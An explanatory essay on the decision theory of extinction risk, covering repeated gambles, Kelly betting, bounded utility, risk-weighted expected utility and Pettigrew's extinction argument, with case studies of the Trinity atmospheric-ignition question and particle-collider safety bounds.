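If the risk is 0.5%, each gamble is clearly worth taking, and expected utility rises while survival becomes very unlikely.

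| Gambles taken at a 0.5% risk | Chance of survival | Survivors' welfare, compared with the start | Expected utility, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 1.01 times | 1.005 times |
| 100 | 61% | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 500 | 8% | 145 times | 12 times |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 21,000 times | 139 times |

When gains are lasting, looking ahead to future gambles doesn't change the acceptable risk, because those gambles multiply the value of surviving by the same factor whether or not the agent takes the current one. This bears on a reader's complaint that Goetz's agents never look beyond their next decision.

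With one-off gains, looking ahead isn't even necessary. Suppose the person in the standard case can take any number of gambles in quick succession, each offering 0.4 of a year at a 0.9% risk. Each gain gives her more to lose. After eleven gambles, she has 44.4 years' worth of welfare ahead of her, and the next one is no longer worth taking. The eleven gambles together carry a risk of about 9.5%.

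But the next generation starts again with 40 years each and nothing won. If every generation takes just one 0.9% gamble, humanity lasts 111 generations on average, or about 3,300 years if a generation is 30 years. Goetz worried about this kind of society. An impartial agent would refuse to gamble, even if she expected every later generation to do so. With a constant population, she would be risking about 3,300 years of life for each person now alive, so she would accept a risk of at most about 0.012% for the one-off gain.

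### A card game with no last card

Goetz's card game makes the same problem much worse. Half the cards double the player's utility, a tenth kill the player, and the rest do nothing. Each draw multiplies expected utility by 1.4, so after ten draws it is 29 times its starting value, but the player has only a 35% chance of being alive. After fifty draws, it is 20 million times its starting value, and the chance of being alive is 0.5%.

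However many cards the player has drawn, drawing one more always increases expected utility. So there is no best number of cards to draw, and a player who keeps maximizing expected utility will certainly die. Goetz realized that this counted against his premise, and suggested that his whole essay might "boil down to" the conclusion that maximizing expected utility is not the right thing to do.

In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing, double or nothing each time. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, but the chance that anything survives ten rounds is about 1 in 840.

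FTX collapsed later that year, and many people blamed this way of thinking. The LessWrong post *flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* objects that Bankman-Fried's main failing was recklessness about real consequences rather than taking expected value seriously. That is a fair point about FTX, since a person can maximize expected value without misjudging the odds, but it doesn't make the game more attractive to someone who knows the exact odds.

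### Why smaller bets don't help

Professional gamblers avoid ruin by betting only part of their money. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each bet, and a win doubles her stake. If she stakes everything ten times in a row, she has a 0.6% chance of having any money left. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, which here is 20% of her money each time. If she bets that much, her money typically grows by about 2% a round, and she never loses all of it.

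One reader proposed this as an answer to Goetz, arguing that people can almost always stake less than everything. That is true of money, but a person can't put only a fifth of humanity's existence at risk of extinction. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.2% makes the loss less likely but no smaller. The Effective Altruism Forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* attributes ruin to staking everything at once and doing so repeatedly, as in Russian roulette. Humanity could stake less than everything only if a failure would leave survivors elsewhere who could recover.

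Kelly's rule can't set an acceptable risk of extinction either. It amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Anyone who applied it to humanity's future would refuse every risk of extinction, however small, and so reject the continuity axiom.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

The reader who could think of no prize for which he would draw a card replied that his utility might have an upper limit, in which case nobody could keep doubling it. A draw is worth taking if the prize is worth more than 1.2 times his present life, because half of 1.2 is 0.6, which equals the tenth of his life that he expects to lose plus the half that the prize would replace. If he would refuse every possible prize, his present life must already be at least 83% as good as any life could be. Few people would say that of themselves, though Jones's average American,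 at 6 out of a possible 7 (about 86%), would also refuse.

A ceiling also limits the total risk an agent will ever take. Suppose she accepts only gambles that don't lower her expected utility. After any number of them, her expected utility is her chance of survival, $P$, multiplied by the average utility she has if she survives. That average can't exceed the ceiling, $U_{max}$, so

$$P \geq \frac{U_{now}}{U_{max}}.$$

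If her present life is worth half the ceiling, she will never accept gambles that together give her less than a 50% chance of survival. This is a good answer to Goetz's claim that repeated gambling makes extinction inevitable, but it applies only while the same utility function governs every choice. A series of selfish generations, each with its own ceiling, can still gamble until nobody is left.

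### Recklessness and timidity

Limiting utility creates problems of its own, and so does every alternative. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a person on her deathbed who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces their probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with less than a 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of working, and she dies that night.

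Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness.* For any certain benefit, however good, some arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better.
- *Timidity.* Sometimes no increase in a benefit, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity.* A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

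The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, some larger benefit always makes up for a slight fall in probability. Enough of these steps will make the probability as small as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

An agent who maximizes expected utility is reckless if her utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. A reckless agent would accept a 99.9999% risk of extinction for a future slightly more than a million times as good as the present one. She would also prefer any chance of an infinitely good future to the certainty of a very good finite one.

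Beckstead and Thomas give a case that makes timidity look less sensible. A timid theory might hold that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and if it wins, a machine saves 1,000 people. An engineer could redesign the machine so that it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. This is obviously an improvement. She could then make it save 100,000 people 99% of the time and 998 otherwise. After 1,000 such redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every redesign was an improvement, the final machine is better than the original, and the timid theory is wrong.

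A ceiling on utility also makes decisions on Earth depend on distant facts that no one here can change. Suppose an agent's utility is $y/(y+40)$, where $y$ is the number of good years that exist, so it never reaches 1. If only one person is alive, with 40 years left, the agent accepts a 0.50% risk for a one-off gain of 0.4 good years. If people in a distant galaxy will enjoy another 4,000 good years whatever happens here, the acceptable risk rises to 0.98%, even though the gamble is the same. Beckstead and Thomas think it strange that the importance of what people do here should depend so heavily on places they cannot affect.

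Giving up transitivity would let the dying woman accept each trade without preferring the last ticket to the first. But she would then have no consistent ranking of the tickets, so which one she ends up with could depend on the order in which the devil offers them. Beckstead and Thomas leave this option to others.

The forum post *puzzles for some* replies that an agent can look at where the whole series leads and choose how far to go, rather than judging each step separately. This is sensible advice for anyone facing a hundred gambles that each carry a 1% risk of extinction, because a 37% chance of survival is much harder to overlook than a 1% risk. But it doesn't escape the proof. An agent who plans to stop after 100 trades still has to rank that plan against stopping after 101, and she is timid if no prize could persuade her to make one more trade.

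People might also try to avoid recklessness by ignoring very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas point out that any outcome is improbable when described in enough detail, so people following this rule could end up ignoring everything. They construct a better version, under which people ignore only unusually good and unusually bad results, except to break ties, but it is still timid. The ignored extinction risks would also add up, as they would under an exemption for one-in-a-billion chances.

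### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a more systematic kind of caution in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, rational people can care about how good and bad outcomes are spread, not just about their average. Suppose a gamble has three outcomes with utilities $u_1 \leq u_2 \leq u_3$ and probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

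$$u_1 + R(p_2+p_3)\,(u_2-u_1) + R(p_3)\,(u_3-u_2).$$

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $R$ of the probability of doing at least that well. If $R(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $R(p)$ is smaller than $p$, as with $p^{1.5}$, improvements count for less, so the agent is cautious.

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another, she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher average, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. If she weights probabilities by $R(p)=p^{1.5}$, the second reserve is worth $0.5^{1.5} \times 100$, or about 35 species, which is less than 49, so she chooses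 the first.

Caution of this kind violates the independence axiom. The French economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that many people violate it. They prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function for money can explain both preferences, but Buchak's theory can.

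In the standard case, Buchak's theory makes less difference than one might expect. With an exponent of 1.5, the gamble is worth $(1-r)^{1.5}\times 40.4$, and the acceptable risk falls from 0.99% to 0.66%. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that a reasonable person could care about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. That weighting corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, which lowers the acceptable risk only to 0.38%.

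The same is true of the card game. With an exponent of 1.5, a draw is worth $0.9^{1.5}+0.5^{1.5}$, or 1.21 times the player's present utility, so a moderately cautious player still draws. At Buchak's limit, a draw is worth 0.93 times her present utility, so she refuses. But she would accept if the prize were large enough, because the theory does not bound utility. As Beckstead and Thomas note, the theory therefore does not prevent recklessness.

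### Does caution favor extinction?

Caution has a much larger effect if survival could turn out worse than extinction. Pettigrew aims his argument at longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and a good one. He considers four ways the future could go and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. The last column of the table gives the weight of each in Buchak's theory with an exponent of 1.5.

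| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years for 10 billion people at a time | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10<sup>11</sup> | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years for 10 billion people at a time | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 7 million |

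The long happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one, but after risk-weighting it has only about a fifth as much weight, because the theory gives the best outcome less weight than its small probability and the worst outcome slightly more than its probability.

Pettigrew then compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works toward a painless end to humanity, increases it by the same amount. Donating to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years in expectation. But a person with Buchak's kind of caution should give to the Quiet End Foundation, accepting a small risk of extinction even with no gain in return, and would rather do nothing than help the Happy Future Fund.

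The result depends heavily on the numbers. With an exponent of 1.5, it reverses if the probability of the miserable future is below about 1 in 24 million instead of 1 in 10 million, or if the happy future is about three times as good as Pettigrew assumed. With an exponent of 2, it holds until that probability falls to about 1 in 100 million. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so the model gives little reason to prefer either charity, though it does show that caution is not always a reason to protect humanity.

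Pettigrew doesn't say whether people should accept the conclusion. He expects many to treat it as a reason to reject the longtermists' theory of value, or the idea that only consequences matter. One reader thought it was a better reason to reject Buchak's theory, because the theory's main attraction is that it fits people's intuitions about risk, and most people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future. Pettigrew answered that expected utility also has very unintuitive results on this scale, and that ordinary people may not be utilitarians.

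### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Pettigrew has a second argument, meant to apply even to people who aren't cautious themselves. In his example, the leader of eight roped hikers has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to climb a dangerous slope. The hikers all want to reach the top equally, and would all mind an injury equally. She knows that five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that people who might harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are cautious about risk, and future people probably will be too, so he thinks anyone who chooses on their behalf may have to favor the Quiet End Foundation.

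Buchak had defended a stricter principle, that someone choosing for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless they know otherwise. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, because it would forbid a risk even if the chance that the other person would object were only one in a million.

Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes doesn't support Pettigrew's conclusion. He imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who are equally rich, benefit equally from money and have the preferences Allais described. Under one plan, Afryea gets $1 million for certain and Beom-seok has a 10% chance of $5 million. Under the other, Afryea gets a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing and Beom-seok has an 11% chance of $1 million. Both prefer the first plan. But Mogensen arranges the lottery so that, whichever ticket comes up, the two plans pay out the same pair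 of sums and can differ only in who gets which.

Someone who cares only about total welfare must therefore be indifferent between the plans, however cautious she is, while someone who respects Afryea's and Beom-seok's attitudes to risk will choose the first plan. The second person has to work out how good each plan is for each individual, given that individual's attitude to risk, before combining the results. Pettigrew instead combines everyone's welfare first and then applies an attitude to risk to the total.

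The order matters because Mogensen's method doesn't work for people who may never exist. A person has no level of welfare in outcomes where she is never born, so we can't calculate how good the gamble is for her. One version of Harsanyi's observer avoids this problem by counting never existing as zero welfare, but Mogensen finds it incredible that nonexistent people have any level of welfare. If we instead counted only people who are sure to exist, respect for attitudes to risk would have little bearing on the distant future.

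He also tries working out each person's prospects assuming a particular population exists, and then applying the same caution to the uncertainty about which population will exist. This can make a plan look worse merely because it might add someone with a life worth living. In his example, the plan's value falls from 6.67 to 4.56, although nobody else's welfare changes in any outcome.

Pettigrew replied that people have to justify only their choice of a risk function to others, not every decision they make with it. Mogensen answers persuasively that any duty to justify that choice must come from respect for other people, and that it would be odd for respect to allow a plan that both parties would rather avoid. His objection does not defeat Pettigrew's first argument, because a cautious longtermist who relies on her own attitude to risk is not deferring to anyone.

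## Two real decisions: the first atomic test and particle colliders

Goetz began his essay with a real gamble, the first test of an atomic bomb. American physicists carried it out in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, under the code name Trinity. Three years earlier, some of them had wondered whether such an explosion might set fire to the air. Physicists have since faced similar questions about particle colliders, machines that smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at nearly the speed of light. In both cases people put numbers on the danger, so we can compare those numbers with the risks that different agents would accept.

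### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe described how the worry began. In 1942, Bethe and about seven other physicists were discussing bomb designs in Berkeley when Edward Teller asked what would happen to the air around an exploding bomb. Two nitrogen nuclei can react and release energy, so if the bomb made the air hot enough, each reaction might set off more.

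J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person. Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem and found ignition extremely unlikely. He thought that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this, but that Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying. Emil Konopinski later studied the problem more thoroughly at Los Alamos. By the time of the test, Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the air would burn.

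The best-known version of the calculation is a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 14, 1946, thirteen months after the test. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from reactions than it loses. Hot electrons radiate energy, and air is too transparent to trap it. The three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though only narrowly at the highest ones. Even if all its energy went into the air, a bomb would have to burn about 1.5 million kilograms of nuclear material to heat enough air to those temperatures, compared with the roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium in the Trinity bomb.

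They ended more cautiously, noting a distant possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way. They thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

Bethe (1946) was more confident in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He compared the bomb with the stars, which contain the same elements as air and water. A bomb heats the air around it to about a million degrees, while the center of an ordinary star is about 20 million. Even there, the carbon would take millions of years to burn up. He concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins".

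Later work supported him. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported calculations by physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, who could now use measured reaction rates. They exaggerated these rates and simulated a 375-megaton explosion, far larger than any real one. The reactions in the air stopped after producing less than 2.5% of the energy the explosion had put in. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

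This is very strong evidence that the Trinity test could not have ignited the air, but it doesn't show that physicists were entitled to be completely certain of that in July 1945. Teller wrote to Fermi that October that the risk had been greater for the first test than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

### Where "three in a million" came from

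Goetz took his figure from a book by Ed Regis, who wrote that some of the bomb's makers had calculated a three-in-a-million chance of incinerating the Earth. The number goes back to an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage, in which Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had proved that the chance of vaporizing the Earth was more than about three in a million. She added that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

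Three in a million was therefore the largest risk Compton said he would accept, but later writers treated it as an estimate of the actual risk. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, did so in a 1975 article that warned of an "ultimate catastrophe". In Horgan's account it is also an estimate, but the number is one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Nobody seems to have calculated a figure "slightly less" than the limit either. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the report by Konopinski and his colleagues that would yield a probability. In 2000 he asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. In 1976 Bethe had instead blamed Buck, saying that she had completely misunderstood Compton.

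Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected Buck. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Compton died three years after the interview. Compton also told her that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, that means refusing every risk of extinction, however small, which would violate the continuity axiom. A limit of three in a million is compatible with the axiom, so Compton can't have meant both statements literally.

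### Would the test have been worth a real risk?

Suppose the chance of disaster really had been three in a million. Goetz called accepting it an easy decision, because without a bomb the scientists were much more likely to die in the war or live under Nazi or Japanese rule. That fear was sensible when the project began. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to press ahead because German scientists might be building a bomb too. But Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test, and Japan was in no position to conquer the United States.

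A scientist who cared only about himself would have needed little reason to accept the risk of the first atomic test. If he had 30 good years left, a three-in-a-million risk of ending all life would have shortened his life by about 47 minutes on average. If the bomb reduced his own chance of dying in the war by one in a thousand, he should have accepted a risk of up to one in a thousand.

An impartial agent has to consider everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to 6,900 deaths on average. The table assumes that the test would shorten the war and save 100,000 lives, after subtracting the people the bombs killed, and that each person saved would have 30 good years left.

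| Who judges the test | Assumed gain | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding scientist | His own chance of dying in the war falls by 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Impartial agent counting the living | 100,000 lives saved | 1 in 23,000 |
| Impartial agent also counting 10<sup>16</sup> future people | 100,000 lives saved | 4 in a trillion |

The first two agents would go ahead at Compton's limit, and the third would refuse. But the assumed gain is very uncertain. The bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and historians still disagree about how much they shortened the war. If they saved no lives on balance and did no other good, both impartial agents should have refused any risk.

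The third agent might have judged differently in 1942. Suppose the project made a Nazi victory one percentage point less likely, and such a victory would have made every later life 1% worse. The project would then have brought a lasting expected gain of one part in 10,000, so she should have accepted a risk of about one in 10,000, more than 30 times Compton's limit. By July 1945 that reason no longer applied. The project had also created weapons that might one day end civilization, and someone who cares about the far future would have to count that against it.

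### The cosmic-ray argument

In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people worried that it might destroy the Earth. The main fear was strange matter, a hypothetical substance containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If a collision made a negatively charged strangelet, a small lump of this substance, it might attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter until it had consumed the planet. People also feared that a collision might shift space into a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light. When CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, public concern shifted to black holes.

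Physicists answered with an argument from cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike everything in space. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used it in 1983. In outline, it is this:

1. Cosmic rays cause collisions like those in a collider, many of them at much higher energies.
2. Such collisions have struck the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, and have happened elsewhere in the universe in enormous numbers.
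3. If they often produced something that destroys planets or stars, the Moon would probably be gone and astronomers would see stars being destroyed.
4. The Moon is still there and the stars look normal, so the danger from a few years of collider experiments must be small.

The comparison isn't exact, because debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon moves fast and might fly apart or pass straight through, while a head-on collision in a collider can leave debris almost at rest. Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually fall into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. The observed number of supernovae therefore limits how often this can happen.

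Even this argument has a loophole, which *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, takes from another of Kent's papers. If strangelets usually lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years, those formed in a collider could destroy the Earth, but almost none of those formed in space would last long enough to reach a star. The study adds that such gaps do not mean the danger was high.

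Brookhaven's own reviewers, Wit Busza and colleagues, used the Moon's survival to calculate three bounds on the risk, which depended on their assumptions. Max Tegmark and Bostrom later calculated a bound for accelerators in general. The last column of the table shows each bound multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Reviewers | Upper bound on the risk | Average deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
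| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion over ten years | 0.12 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 over ten years | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, quick destruction | 1 in 50 million over ten years | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 over ten years | 12,000 |
| Tegmark and Bostrom | 1 in a trillion per year | 0.006 per year |

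As Kent stresses, these figures are bounds, not estimates. They show how large the risk could be without contradicting what astronomers see, and the true risk could be zero. Busza and colleagues' figures correspond to a danger at which the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. For 95% confidence that the risk was below the bound, each figure would need to be about three times as large.

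### How small is small enough?

Dar and colleagues called their main bound safe and stringent, and said Brookhaven could safely run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their bound allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth within that time. In their first version, Busza and colleagues described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed such remarks and relied on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets could not exist.

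Kent argued that the bounds were not reassuring enough by themselves, even for someone who gives no weight to future people. He thought the government would not have approved the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. If people are averse to risk, a one-in-50-million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as those certain deaths. His judgment seems right for bystanders. Workers are different because they took the job, and people do accept large projects that kill some of them. By the official count, 96 workers died building the Hoover Dam.

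Kent also compared the collider's risk with British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of killing about five people below one in a million. For the same expected number of deaths, the risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 10<sup>-15</sup> a year. He estimated that 10<sup>17</sup> people might yet be born if humanity lasts another billion years. Counting them lowers the limit to 10<sup>-22</sup> a year.

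These limits leave out the benefits of the experiment, as Kent partly concedes. British regulators may also be too strict about nuclear waste, so the standards could equally be made consistent by relaxing the rules there. His point about the 120 deaths still holds, because people who imagine those deaths can take the benefits into account.

Some officials suggested that an artificial risk might be acceptable if it were smaller than the natural risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which is roughly one in a billion a year. Dar and colleagues' main bound, at two in a billion a year, narrowly fails this test. Kent rejects the test anyway, because an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die naturally.

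Richard Posner, an American judge, included the collider's benefits in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed a one-in-ten-million chance each year that the collider would cause it. The expected loss is then $60 million a year, so the scientific benefits would have to exceed the cost of the machine by more than that. At Dar and colleagues' bound, the expected loss would be only $1.2 million a year. However, Posner's cost of extinction is low even if future people count for nothing. It comes to $100,000 for each person then alive, a hundredth of what American agencies pay to save a life.

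In 2009 Bruce Tonn, who studies long-term policy, proposed an acceptable extinction risk of about 10<sup>-20</sup>, based on what living people owe to later generations. Like Kent's stricter limit, this is far below the natural risk from asteroids. It is also hard to see how anyone could show that an experiment meets Tonn's limit, because the chance of human error in the assessment is much higher.

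### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point into a correction. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Write $X$ for the disaster and $A$ for the argument being sound. The probability that matters is

$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Then

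$$P(X) \approx 10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 0.001\times 0.001 \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. A lower figure in the report would therefore barely change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of odds below 10<sup>-40</sup> for a black-hole disaster at CERN. If the reader used that figure in place of one in a billion, her answer would still be about one in a million.

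Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Brookhaven had been running its collider for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found that the original reasoning was flawed because the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this by using the Earth's formation date. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late.

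The chance of disaster given a flaw is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues applied their formula to CERN, assuming that society would accept at most 1,000 deaths on average. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one-in-10,000 chance of a flawed argument, the risk is acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume this without a further argument.

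A strangelet disaster would require five conditions to hold: strange matter is stable, negatively charged lumps of it exist, the collider makes one, the lump survives, and it then grows. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of holding, the chance of disaster would be 0.001%. This is only a partial argument that the risk is small, because a single mistake in physicists' theories could make several of the conditions more likely at once.

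Independent safety arguments help for the same reason. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Mangano gave three reasons not to fear black holes at CERN. Several theories imply that small black holes evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and if they were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already destroyed it. Stable, uncharged black holes would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The true chance is probably higher because the arguments share some physics.

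One of Goetz's readers had applied a similar correction to Trinity, arguing that the scientists should have put the chance of a mistake at one in 1,000 or more. He mentioned Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one kind of lithium. But a mistake at Trinity would not necessarily have led to disaster. Castle Bravo released two to four times its predicted energy, while Bethe's calculations left a margin of many powers of ten.

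### Goetz's guess about CERN

Goetz made his own correction and put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth at about one in a million. He thought there was at least a one-in-ten chance that CERN's safety report contained a basic arithmetic error. He also thought that any disaster plausible enough for clever people to have thought of it should be given a starting probability above one in a billion.

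He also misread the figures he was criticizing. He wrote that CERN's reviewers had put the risk at no more than one in 10<sup>31</sup>. That number appears to be their count of how many times the equivalent of CERN's whole experimental program has already occurred in nature, which is about a billion times for the Sun multiplied by roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars. He contrasted it with Rees's figure of one in 50 million, which matches Dar and colleagues' bound for Brookhaven.

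Goetz objected that astronomers might not notice if cosmic rays had turned other stars into black holes. Giddings and Mangano had largely met this objection, since their argument relies on dense stars that astronomers can see are still there. Goetz's general point about human error is sound, but most arithmetic errors would not overturn a conclusion with such a large margin. His figure follows from a one-in-ten chance of error only if the chance of disaster given an error is one in 100,000, and he offered no reason for that number.

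Even so, he thought it rational to run the collider, because it would probably improve people's lives by more than one part in a million. If that improvement lasted forever, an impartial agent could accept his one-in-a-million risk no matter how many future people she counted. But CERN could have waited, and if ten more years of checking would have made the experiment safe, running it early gained only ten years of the improvement. If we count only people alive now, with 40 years left each, that gain justifies a risk of about one in 4 million. If we also count 10<sup>16</sup> future people, it justifies a risk of about one in 11 trillion.

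### Probability or welfare?

Bethe and Dudley disagreed only about the probability of catastrophe, and so did Goetz and CERN's reviewers. Better physics can settle such disputes, as it did the one over whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

Kent's dispute with CERN was different because he and Alvaro de Rujula could have accepted the same bound on the risk and still disagreed. De Rujula, who led CERN's review panel and was one of Dar's co-authors, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. For one person with 40 years left, a one-in-50-million risk shortens life by about 25 seconds on average, and Kent himself compares it with an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. The risk looks serious only to someone who adds up the losses of 6 billion people.

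The difference matters most if the benefits go mainly to physicists. Suppose 10,000 of them each receive the one-off gain of 0.4 of a year from a collider, and nobody else gains anything. A self-regarding physicist with 40 years left would accept a risk of 0.99%. An impartial agent counting 6.5 billion living people would accept a risk of one in 65 million, so Dar and colleagues' bound would be slightly too high for her, but Tegmark and Bostrom's would be low enough. If she also counted 10<sup>16</sup> future people, she would accept only one in 175 trillion, and both bounds would be too high.

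Whose welfare counts also determines whether the correction for flawed arguments changes the decision. When everyone alive receives the one-off gain, someone who counts only the living accepts a risk of up to 0.99%, so she should go ahead whether the risk is one in a billion or one in a million. Someone who counts 10<sup>16</sup> future people accepts a risk of up to about five in a billion. She would go ahead if she took the safety report in the example at face value, but would refuse if she allowed for the chance that it was wrong.
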